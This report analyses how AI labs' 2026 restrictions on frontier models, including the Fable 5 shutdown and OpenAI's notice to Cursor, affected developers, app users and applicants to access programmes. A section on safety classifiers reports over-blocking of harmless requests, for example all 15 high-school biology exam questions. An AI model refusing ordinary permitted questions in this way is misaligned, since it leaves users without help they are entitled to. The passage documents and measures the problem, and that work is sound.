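Anthropic's decline looks large partly because the study measures it from the launch week, when many people were trying Fable 5. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic's traffic at the end of June was up by more than a fifth, but its share was down 1.5 points because OpenRouter's total traffic had grown faster.

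Another weakness is that the eight companies in the study account for nearly 100% of the traffic in the first two weeks, which leaves almost none for xAI and the others that sell through OpenRouter. The study probably counts only the most-used models. A second source does support its figure for GLM's share. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) puts Z.ai at about 570 billion tokens a day, or 6.8% of a total of roughly 250 trillion a month. Both of Sacra's totals are much higher than the study's, but the share is about the same.

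GLM gained several points in June, but it's much harder to say that the shutdown caused this. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, four days after the export order (the study puts the gap at one day), with a permissive licence and at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, so it would have attracted developers anyway. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so nobody knows what its normal traffic would have been. Sacra also reports that OpenRouter's total traffic had nearly tripled since March, driven by Chinese labs, so their growth began well before the order.

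The timing of GLM's rise in traffic fits a product launch much better than it fits developers switching from Fable 5. After Fable 5 was withdrawn, GLM's traffic fell to 42 billion tokens on Saturday 13 June and 36 billion on Sunday, and it was still only 50 billion on Monday. It jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. Most of Tuesday's traffic went to the older GLM-5.1, perhaps because some coding tools routed requests there automatically until GLM-5.2 was widely available, though the study's data can't confirm this.

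The shutdown may still have made developers more willing to try GLM-5.2 when it arrived. Checking this would require records of which accounts used Fable 5 on 11 June and which models those accounts used a week later, and only OpenRouter and the labs have those records. OpenRouter's rankings probably overstate how many builders changed supplier because, as Tunguz cautions, they miss direct purchases from the labs.

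The developers quoted in the study disagreed about GLM-5.2. Some finished small projects in a weekend for $20 and noticed nothing wrong, while others complained that the model reasoned in circles. Reuters quoted Poe Zhao describing the change as "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning developers sent some work to the new model and kept the rest where it was.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

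Cursor had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years when SpaceX bought it. Their contract had a change-of-control clause, which lets one party end the agreement if the other is taken over. Suppliers want such clauses because a competitor could buy a customer they trusted. OpenAI had to cancel quickly or remain bound by the contract, and it gave notice on 28 August, two weeks after the sale closed.

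Under the notice, Cursor could keep its existing OpenAI models until 12 November but would get no new ones, and OpenAI specifically named its forthcoming Astra model. Press coverage concentrated on the November date, which OpenAI later postponed, but the ban on new models affected Cursor sooner. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Cursor's own service didn't get the GPT-6 models until the agreement of 2 December. For about three months, Cursor was therefore selling OpenAI's older models while OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, could use the newest.

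Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, wrote on X that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Many people on X didn't believe it. Even if the figure is right, it measures traffic, not revenue, and some customers may have paid for Cursor because they could use an OpenAI model for the hardest tenth of their work. Still, Cursor was in a strong position because it also offered Claude and Gemini models, Anthropic promised more capacity for Claude, and Cursor's new owner made Grok.

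In *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), Arnal Dayaratna, an analyst at the research firm IDC, gives a reason for the cutoff that fits OpenAI's stated worry about contract violations. Dayaratna says Cursor produced a large, well-organised stream of OpenAI outputs on debugging, code review and long programming tasks, which would be excellent material for distilling a better Grok. Nobody had accused Cursor of doing this. He also notes that OpenAI stood to gain, since developers who wanted its best models in a purpose-built coding tool would have more reason to use Codex.

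Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Truell immediately said Cursor was talking to OpenAI about a solution. The December agreement brings the whole GPT-6 family to the tool, now called Grok Build, and according to Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026), it will also open Astra to more developers and businesses. Constantin reports that OpenAI got stronger protections over how its models' outputs can be used, apparently in return, but gives no further detail. If distillation was the real concern, the two companies found a way to address it without a cutoff.

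A small company could not expect the same treatment as Cursor, which had a custom contract with a notice period, an owner worth negotiating with and other labs eager to supply it. Windsurf got less than a week's notice. Cursor's users had even less control. The Next Web observed that their notice came from a contract they had never seen.

### What a user's own API key preserved

Users who supplied their own API key would have kept access to OpenAI's models in only part of Cursor. An OpenAI help page listed three options.

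| Option | What it covered | How the user paid |
|---|---|---|
| Own OpenAI API key | Chat and Agent, when run on the user's own computer | OpenAI's API prices, on top of any Cursor subscription |
| Codex extension | A separate OpenAI agent in a panel inside the editor | ChatGPT subscription or API prices |
| Gateway such as Amazon Bedrock | Chat and Agent on the user's own computer, possibly without some controls | The gateway's charges |

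A user's own API key didn't work with Cursor Tab, which suggests code as the user types, or with Auto, which picks a model for each request. It also didn't work with cloud agents, scheduled automations, or Cursor's command-line tool, API and software development kit. Those features depended on models that Cursor supplied. A company that used an OpenAI model to run cloud agents that fixed bugs overnight would have had to choose another model for them.

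While an OpenAI key was switched on, Cursor blocked requests to its own Composer 2.5 and to Grok 4.5. A user who complained of the errors in the forum thread *Bad request error when using cursor models with openai api key enabled* learned that this was expected behaviour.

Dayaratna adds that a user's own key doesn't replace the billing and model selection that Cursor manages for its customers. This is an annoyance for a single programmer, but a firm with 200 programmers would have to issue keys, set spending limits and track a second bill, and its costs would vary with use. The app maker loses its margin on the model, though it may keep the customer. Relying on users' own keys doesn't work for an app that runs mostly in the background, or for one whose users are lawyers or teachers who don't know what an API key is.

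### Earlier cutoffs in Italy and China

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT comes closer to a clean measurement of what developers lose than either of the 2026 cases, because it affected Italy but not neighbouring countries. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March, after the data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data, and restored it about four weeks later.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used activity on the code-hosting site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), covers more than 8,000 people. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time, which helps explain the recovery.

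Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), uses a larger sample of over 36,000 people and finds that the effects varied with experience. Without ChatGPT, experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. The ban took a chatbot away from individuals rather than a component out of anyone's product, so it is weak evidence about lost sales. It does suggest that the first few days are the worst and that people find substitutes quickly, sometimes even when they aren't allowed to.

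In July 2024 OpenAI began to block API traffic from mainland China, about two weeks after warning developers there. Chinese suppliers, including Alibaba and Zhipu, immediately offered those developers free tokens and help with moving. If a rival supplier has a good enough model, it has an obvious reason to pay part of a stranded customer's switching costs.

### What has to move when a product changes model

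Switching cost is the time, money and quality lost in moving a product to another model. Changing the address the software sends its requests to may take an hour, but the rest of the move takes longer.

The first problem is the company's prompts, which it will have tuned over months to one model's behaviour. A contract-review company's old model may have needed an explicit instruction to quote clauses exactly, while the next model may follow the same instruction so literally that it stops summarising.

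Testing is the only way to discover such problems before customers do. If the company has 300 contracts in which lawyers have already marked the risky clauses, it can find out in an afternoon how well a new model does on them. Building that collection during an outage would take weeks.

Agents add a newer difficulty because they work through long tasks in many steps and have to keep track of what they have done and why. Mozilla.ai's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* describes how the labs now handle these records. With OpenAI's API, a developer can let OpenAI store the conversation, or can store it and send it back with every request. Developers who store the conversation themselves also store the model's hidden reasoning, but in encrypted form. When the conversation gets too long, OpenAI can compress it into another encrypted item. The developer can save these items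 and return them to OpenAI but can't read them or translate them for another lab's model. Anthropic and Google encrypt their models' reasoning too.

When OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning from one step to the next and compressed long conversations, the model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. A developer who avoids these features to stay independent of the lab would therefore get worse results and higher bills, even if the lab never withdraws anything.

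A developer can move a half-finished task to another lab's model by asking the old model for a plain-text summary. The summary keeps the conclusions but loses the reasoning behind them, so the new model has to work some of it out again. After a sudden shutdown, the old model is no longer available to write one. On 12 June, developers whose agents had been saving readable notes could resume with Opus 4.8 or another lab's model. Developers who had relied only on Fable 5's stored reasoning might have had to start those tasks again. Cursor's users had 76 days' notice, so they could have let their tasks finish.

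Long-term memory causes similar trouble if the lab stores it. A developer may not be able to export what the model has remembered about each customer, and a second model can't use it. Labs also train models to work with their own harnesses, the software a model uses to open files, run commands and browse the web. A model often does worse in a general-purpose harness, so a developer who has built on the lab's version may have to rebuild much of it.

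Mozilla.ai recommends keeping the primary record of an agent's work in an open format and treating the lab's encrypted version as a temporary aid. It has a commercial interest in this advice because it makes Otari, a tool for managing several labs' models. The advice still seems sound, particularly for tasks that run for days. A product that answers one question at a time has little stored state to lose, so its developer can mostly ignore the problem.

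### What an outage might cost

The following estimate uses invented numbers. Suppose a company has revenue of R dollars a month, and a share s of it depends on one model. With a substitute, the company keeps a fraction q of that part. For an outage of d days, in a month of 30, the lost revenue is

R × s × (1 − q) × d/30.

Take revenue of $100,000 a month, 60% of it tied to the model, a substitute that keeps 80% of that part, and an outage of 18 days, about as long as Fable 5's. The loss is $100,000 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6, or $7,200. It changes a great deal with the quality of the substitute:

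| Dependent revenue that the substitute keeps | Revenue lost in 18 days |
|---|---|
| 95% | $1,800 |
| 80% | $7,200 |
| 50% | $18,000 |
| None | $36,000 |

These sums leave out the cost of moving to another model. If two engineers spend a week on it at $4,000 each, the company spends $8,000, more than it loses in sales in the 80% case.

A company that loses revenue may not lose profit if the substitute model is cheaper. Suppose the company was spending $20,000 a month on the withdrawn model, and the substitute costs half as much per request. With 20% less use, its bill falls to $8,000 a month. Over 18 days it saves $7,200, the same amount it lost in sales. Something like this could have happened to companies that moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. They may have lost little beyond their engineers' time.

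A bigger danger is that customers don't come back. The $7,200 figure holds only if they all return on the day the model does. In the 80% case, the company loses $12,000 a month during the outage, and if half of that loss is permanent, it loses another $72,000 over the following year. The length of the outage then matters less than whether customers had time to find an alternative.

The losses from a slow switch are the main argument for keeping a second model ready. For example, an unprepared company might need five days to switch, during which the dependent part of its product doesn't work, and then spend 13 days on a substitute that keeps 80% of the dependent revenue. It would lose $10,000 and then $5,200, or $15,200 in total, while a prepared company that used the substitute for all 18 days would lose $7,200. If the five-day failure also drove away a tenth of the dependent revenue for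 a year, the unprepared company would lose another $72,000. Preparation would then save $80,000 if an outage happened.

OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5%, according to Sacra. If the company spends $30,000 a month on models and buys them all through such a gateway, it pays $1,500 a month for the ability to switch quickly. Keeping its prompts and tests working with the second model adds $1,000 a month, which brings the total cost of readiness to $30,000 a year. That is worth paying if the chance of an outage in a year is above 37.5%, which is $30,000 divided by $80,000. If the company instead opened an account with a second lab and connected to it directly, it would pay only the $12,000 a year for prompts and testing, and the threshold would fall to 15%.

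One of the three leading labs suddenly withdrew its best public model in 2026. That is a rate of one in three per lab per year, but a single event can't establish a rate. The lab's other models kept running, so the cheapest precaution, a tested fallback to an older model from the same lab, would have been enough, except for a company that lost its whole account.

The formula also leaves out competitors, though q depends just as much on what they can offer as on the substitute. No app had Fable 5 in the second half of June, so a customer who was unhappy with Opus 4.8 couldn't get the better model by switching apps. When a lab cuts off one company, that company's rivals keep the model and its customers can switch to them. If the company in the example kept 95% of its dependent revenue in a general outage but only 70% when it alone lost the model, its loss would rise from $3,000 a month to $18,000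 with the same substitute. A targeted cutoff is also more likely to be permanent, and at that rate it would cost the company $216,000 in a year.

A second lab's model protects a builder against both kinds of loss, as long as that lab is willing to sell access to it. If all the leading labs closed their APIs and kept their best models for their own apps, the builder would have to use an open-weight model, while its customers could get a better model directly from the labs.

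## What changes for people who use consumer AI products

Some people use Claude in Anthropic's own app and others use it inside another company's product, and the same restriction can affect the two groups differently. Anthropic tells its own subscribers what has changed. In an independent app, the developer decides how to respond, and users may notice only that the product costs more or gives worse answers. Most of the evidence on how restrictions affect an AI product's quality, price and privacy comes from Anthropic's Fable models.

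### Answers from a weaker model

Classifiers check every request to Fable 5.2 and each answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains what happens when they detect a restricted subject.

| Subject | Who answers |
|---|---|
| Offensive hacking, such as writing exploits or malware | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Biology useful for both medicine and weapons, such as virology, toxicology and drug design | Claude Opus 5 |
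| Some work on building frontier language models | Claude Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning | No model |

The classifiers also scan files, search results and material from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. The app shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. It then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If they do, the original message may trigger the classifiers again. If a false alarm comes on the third of a user's 20 messages and they don't switch back, Opus writes the last 18 replies.

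Anthropic's apps switch models automatically when a request is blocked, but developers who use the API have to set this up. According to Anthropic's developer guide, they can name a substitute model in each request, and the API then retries a blocked request with that model. If they don't name one, the API returns a refusal. A lawyer who uploads a licence agreement for a virus-based therapy might get an answer from Opus in Claude's own app but an error message in a small company's contract-review app. The company could fix this with a little code.

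Avoiding Fable doesn't avoid the switching altogether, since Anthropic applies a similar system to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

### How often harmless requests are diverted

Anthropic said at launch that a switch occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes requests that Anthropic meant to divert, so it doesn't measure errors alone. A security specialist quoted by SecurityBrief US treated it as an error rate and reported many more false alarms in practice. Routine terms such as "CVE", the label for a catalogued software flaw, often triggered a switch. But Endor Labs, a security company, tested Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks soon after its launch and got no refusals. The classifiers may have treated questions about flaws differently from requests to write code, and Anthropic made them stricter after the June shutdown.

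The most detailed outside test is *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by an unnamed tester. It used 120 questions from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions, and recorded which ones the classifiers blocked.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
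| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The tester ran Fable 5 from a script, and whenever a question was blocked, the script received an error instead of an answer from Opus.

The overall rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary use, because 75 of the questions came from subjects close to what the classifiers target. The sample is also too small to rule out occasional errors in other subjects. If the classifiers wrongly blocked 5% of mathematics, philosophy and econometrics questions, a set of 45 would still have no blocks about one time in ten. But all 15 school biology questions were blocked, which is strong evidence that Fable 5 was nearly useless for that subject at the time.

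Anthropic had expected this. A more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August the company retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless requests. In its own testing, biology switches fell by about 85%. Anthropic expected the biggest improvement in everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. It did not say how many of the remaining switches were mistakes. Rerunning the giraffe question and the other 14 would be an easy way to check for improvement.

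Users can at least see these switches. Fable 5's limits on language-model research were invisible at launch. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic conceded that hiding the limits had been "the wrong tradeoff". Users who don't know about a switch may trust a worse answer when they could have rephrased the question or tried another product.

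### From an allowance to metered credits

Anthropic changed the price of Fable 5 for subscribers several times in six weeks. It first planned to include the model in paid subscriptions until 22 June and then charge for use, because it expected very high demand and wasn't sure it would have enough computing power. The government shutdown interrupted that plan. Anthropic then extended its half-allowance offer three times, moving its end date from 7 July to 19 July, according to nocode.tech's *Fable 5's Free Window Just Closed*.

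| Plan | 9–12 June | 1–19 July | Since 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Not included | Not included | Not included |
| Pro | Included | Up to half of the weekly allowance | Metered credits only |
| Max | Included | Up to half of the weekly allowance | Up to half of the weekly allowance |

Anthropic confirms that the last column also applies to Fable 5.2, apart from some extra use during a limited launch offer. Fable models use up the allowance faster than other Claude models, so half the allowance covers less than half the usual number of messages. Max subscribers who reach the limit can buy credits or switch models.

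Even Max subscribers lost usage on 20 July, when the end of a bonus cut regular limits by 33%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. A subscriber with 150 units a week during the bonus could spend up to 75 on Fable. Afterwards, they had 100 units and could spend up to 50 on Fable.

Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*, Pro subscribers got a single $100 credit that expired on 17 September. How long it lasted depended on the work, though The Decoder expected it to run out quickly. At Fable 5's API prices, which The Decoder says Pro users had to pay, $100 bought 400 exchanges, each with 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. nocode.tech estimates that a substantial review of a program's design costs $1.40, so the credit covered about 70 of them.

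Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes Max subscribers' continued access to competition. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol, and few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a Claude plan without Anthropic's best model. Anthropic hadn't given this as its reason, but the explanation fits the timing. If it is right, competition protected the subscribers who paid the most much more than it protected those on the cheaper plan.

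Fable 5.2 is 20% cheaper per token than Fable 5, but the cost of a task varies much more than that with the effort setting. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives average costs per task on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real project. Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at "High" effort and $44.70 at "Max", where it scored lower than at the setting just below. Three tasks at $6.72 would cost a Pro subscriber about $20, roughly the price of a month's subscription.

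Users who pay by usage can also be charged for requests that are blocked by mistake. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and language-model classifiers block, even if Fable never begins to answer. The charge is meant to discourage people from probing the safeguards in bulk, and Anthropic says these classifiers make the fewest mistakes. If Opus then answers, the user pays for that too, though Anthropic credits part of the cost of sending the conversation to a second model.

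nocode.tech argues that a meter changes how people behave. They experiment less and choose the cheaper model even where the better one would have helped. This is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece and offers no measurements.

### The surcharge for processing in the United States

Customers who need Fable 5.2 to run only on American servers pay 1.1 times the normal rate, or $8.80 per million input tokens and $44 per million output tokens at the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In Claude's own apps, this setting covers a whole organisation, and Anthropic applies the surcharge to usage but not to the per-employee seat fee. The surcharge is optional, and Anthropic restored the model to users globally after the June shutdown, although Tunguz links the surcharge to the shutdown and writes that Fable returned with US-only processing.

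A person using an independent app doesn't see this charge but may still pay for it. If the app's maker promises to keep data in the United States, a request that would otherwise cost it 20 cents costs 22. The maker can absorb the extra cost, raise the subscription price or limit how much each customer uses. It can also move some requests to a cheaper model, and may not tell users which model answered.

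### What the lab keeps

Anthropic keeps requests to its Mythos and Fable models, and their answers, for 30 days to detect misuse. This rule changed nothing for people who use Claude's own apps. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company already stored conversations on consumer plans. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* advises caution about what consumers type into these apps because their conversations are stored.

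The rule affected organisations with a "zero data retention" arrangement, under which Anthropic doesn't store requests and answers after the model has replied. Some of these organisations make apps, so the people most affected may be app users who have no account with Anthropic and whose app once promised that no supplier would keep their words.

Buying through a cloud company can change who holds the data:

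- On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, a customer must turn retention on before using a Fable model, and the data stay in the cloud company's systems. Anthropic's *API and data retention* identifies the cloud company as the data processor, the firm that handles the data on the customer's behalf, for Bedrock and for the version of Claude that Google manages.
- On Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service, Anthropic handles the data as it does for direct customers.
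- On Microsoft Foundry, the setting covers a whole Azure subscription, so a company with zero retention needs a second subscription for Fable.

Anthropic promised not to train on this data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. By default, no employee can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and the reviewers can't alter the log of their access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. If a system wrongly flags a harmless but intimate medical question, Anthropic could therefore keep it for longer and a stranger could read it.

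These promises cover the business traffic that Anthropic retains under the rule, including what people type into independent apps. Separate consumer terms govern conversations in Claude's own apps.

### Health records and children's data

If someone types their symptoms into a health app that runs on Fable 5.2 and deletes their account five days later, the app can erase its own copy at once, but the copy kept for safety monitoring may last another 25 days. The app's privacy policy would have to account for that.

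In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA lets hospitals and insurers give patient records to a supplier only under a contract called a business associate agreement. The law doesn't forbid 30-day storage, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* warns that customers with such agreements can use the Fable models only in certain configurations. HIPAA doesn't cover many symptom trackers and similar apps that people install for themselves, so users of those apps depend more on the developers' promises.

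Services for children under 13 have to follow the US children's privacy rule, COPPA. It requires a written retention policy and lets a service keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for. A fixed 30-day limit fits this rule better than indefinite storage. But a homework app collects a child's question to answer it, and the stored copy is used to detect misuse, so the app's maker would have to justify and disclose that second purpose.

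Anthropic's later concession to banks and other large companies may not help people who use consumer products, because the temporary exemption from retention is for customers' "own internal business applications". Anthropic adds that certain products built on Claude may offer the same exemption to their eligible business customers. A hospital's staff could benefit from either arrangement, but neither clearly covers an app sold directly to patients or parents. Anthropic says it is working to extend the permanent system, in which customers hold the logs, to outside products, for customers who qualify.

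The rule covers only Mythos and Fable models, so the app's maker can keep zero retention by using Opus 5.5 instead. Users keep their privacy but lose some quality. The loss may be small for health questions, since Fable would have passed some of them to Opus anyway.

### Whose app, and whose default

When an independent app loses a model, its users can accept a substitute, move to another independent app, or switch to the app of the lab that withdrew the model. Some apps also let users supply their own API key, as Windsurf did. The lab's app is often good and may be cheaper, but it offers only the lab's own models. A programmer who used Cursor to check Claude's work with GPT would need two subscriptions and have to copy work between two apps. A lawyer who switched from a contract-review app to the lab's app would lose what the contract-review company had built around the model, such as its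 checklists and reference documents.

Other users get a model because a platform has chosen it for them. Tunguz writes that Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, made Claude the default model in its AI agents and in Slack, its workplace chat service. Tunguz calls this a take-it-or-leave-it choice and argues that companies will have to negotiate for the right to change the model. However, the post, whose source links are still blank, doesn't establish whether Salesforce customers can select another model.

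A large company can raise the matter when it renews its Salesforce contract, but its employees and the customers whose complaints a Salesforce agent answers can't. They also have no say if Anthropic restricts the model later. But a platform as large as Salesforce can negotiate notice and a replacement much more easily than a company of five, so its users may see less disruption than those of a small app.

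### Whether an ordinary user would notice

Most AI traffic doesn't go to the best model, and cheaper models have often caught up quickly. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 was cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. Anthropic released it less than two months after Fable 5 went on sale and made it the default for Max subscribers. So people who were priced out of Fable 5 in July but had access to Opus 5 didn't go without much for long.

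Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, and Anthropic recommends it as the starting point for most everyday coding and office work. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Opus 5.5 scores 1,800 in head-to-head comparisons and Fable 5.2 scores 1,785. On the usual scale for such ratings, Opus would win about 52% of the time, a difference few users could notice. When graders check the work against written requirements, Fable scores 66.1% and Opus scores 61.2%.

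The gap is much wider for harder work. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses the kind of projects people pay freelancers to do, Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% and Opus 5.5 scores 21.3%. Fable also leads by about 16 points on scientific research tasks. Someone who asks for recipes and help with emails could lose Fable without noticing, but someone trying to finish a complicated project alone might succeed half as often.

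These comparisons also overstate how well the models that take over blocked requests perform, because Fable 5.2 passes those requests to Opus 5 or Opus 4.8, both older than Opus 5.5.

No study has measured how much consumers lose when labs restrict frontier models. Benchmarks compare models and traffic figures count tokens, but neither shows whether people got what they needed. A trial could give volunteers the same health questions, homework and office tasks, and randomly assign them either Fable or its replacement without telling them which. Experts would grade the results, and researchers would record how long each person took and whether they gave up. A third group could use an app that returned an error, as an independent app may when its developer hasn't arranged a substitute.

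Anthropic's uneven rollouts might also let researchers compare users outside the laboratory. Anthropic updated the biology classifier in its own apps and API on 6 August, before the update reached customers of Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. During that gap, the same harmless question could be answered on one service and blocked on another. With access to the companies' records, researchers could check whether people still on the old classifier rephrased or abandoned their questions more often.

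The July price change would be harder to study because other things changed around the same time. Pro subscribers lost their Fable allowance while Max subscribers kept theirs, but Max limits fell the same day, Pro subscribers had $100 to spend, and Opus 5 arrived soon afterwards. To measure the loss of choice, researchers would need to follow users of an app that lost a model and users of a similar app that kept it. They could then compare how many moved to the lab's own app, what they paid there, and which features they lost.

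## Who still qualifies to build, and what they may build

A lab that restricts a model decides who may use it and, separately, whether approved users may sell products that run on it. Permission to use restricted models has become much easier to get since April 2026, but permission to build on them is still hard to get, and some programmes don't allow it.

### How many people an attack would affect

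Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself. The project started with 11 outside partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more, in more than 15 countries. Axios put the total at more than 200 companies and governments, and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

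Anthropic says a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic did not set that figure as a minimum for joining, but a test based on potential harm still favours software that many others depend on. Two volunteers who maintain a widely used encryption library might pass, while a company that sells scheduling software to 3,000 clinics probably wouldn't.

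Anthropic also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such models. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing had reached one in a thousand of them by June.

### Programmes that take applications

On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants by expanding an existing scheme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, and Glasswing's members move into the highest. OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks. OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for biology and drug research.

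| Programme and tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | 2 days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users each | 2 weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Attack tests on power grids, bank transfers and similar systems | Organisations, up to 25 users each | None |
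| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Analysing malware, checking patches | Organisations, governments and individuals | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised attacks, vulnerability research | Organisations | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Life-sciences research | Organisations and US university labs | Not stated |

OpenAI has approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak, covering thousands of users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. That is about ten times as many organisations as Glasswing had in June, but many of those in Daybreak may have only Blue access.

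An individual gets much more access from Anthropic than from OpenAI. Every tier of Anthropic's programme includes Mythos 5.2, the company's strongest restricted model, so a freelance bug hunter on a $20 plan can use it within the limits of Defense Access, for an additional usage charge. At OpenAI, individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI relaxes its cyber safeguards for Blue users on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but users who have only Blue get the ordinary safeguards on its best models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra.

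Only organisations can get access to GPT-Rosalind, so a biologist between jobs can't qualify, however good their research is. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires an organisation to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and keep the model within a secure group of approved users.

### Proof of identity, and of a track record

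Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also asks for a government ID and looks at signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI says its individual members must also be at least 18 and log in with a physical security key. Organisations submit their legal details, and Persona verifies businesses for OpenAI when OpenAI requests it, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

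For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants proof of experience. A security-testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or with recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm that has neither needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months.

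A firm founded in September 2026 would have to wait until September 2027 to use this route. But if it found a serious flaw with a public model and got the credit in its own name, it could apply at once. Anthropic warns that meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval.

Neither company's published rules exclude applicants by nationality, but location matters. OpenAI offers Daybreak only in some regions and can't approve accounts elsewhere. It limited GPT-Rosalind to US companies in April and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. The plan for academic labs, described in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, is still only for US universities. A university lab in Nairobi would have to apply through an Enterprise or Business agreement.

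An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed reasons the company might refuse an organisation. These included the laws where the organisation operates, the chance that somebody could divert the model to another use, and the chance that a government could compel access to it. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police. The December version omits this list. An honest company could fail on any of these grounds and be unable to fix the problem, and it is now less likely to learn why it was refused.

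### What a rejected applicant can do

A security team that Anthropic turns down can keep using the general models and reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic's rules don't mention an appeal. OpenAI tells applicants who fail its identity check that its support staff can't overturn the decision or describe the checks behind it. GPT-Rosalind applicants with questions should follow the instructions in the decision notice and contact support if these are unclear.

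OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue from the individuals affected. It apologised and invited them to reapply under its current requirements, but didn't promise to restore their access. A researcher who had done nothing wrong could lose the tool in the middle of a project and then fail to meet requirements that didn't exist when they joined.

### Rules for ordinary accounts

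Most developers never need these programmes, because they build on models that anyone can buy. They still have to follow the lab's general rules on identity, location and resale.

Identity checks on ordinary Claude accounts are rare. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* describes a policy that took effect in July and applies mainly to accounts that Anthropic suspects of fraud. Instead of banning these users immediately, Anthropic may let them appeal by proving who they are. This can give them a clearer right of appeal than a security firm has when it fails to get Red Team Access. Persona holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can look at them when reviewing an appeal, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

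Labs also sell only in countries they list as supported. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its exclusions to any company that is more than half owned by firms from places it doesn't serve, such as China. Under that rule, a startup in Singapore, where Claude is available, can't use it if a Chinese company owns most of the startup.

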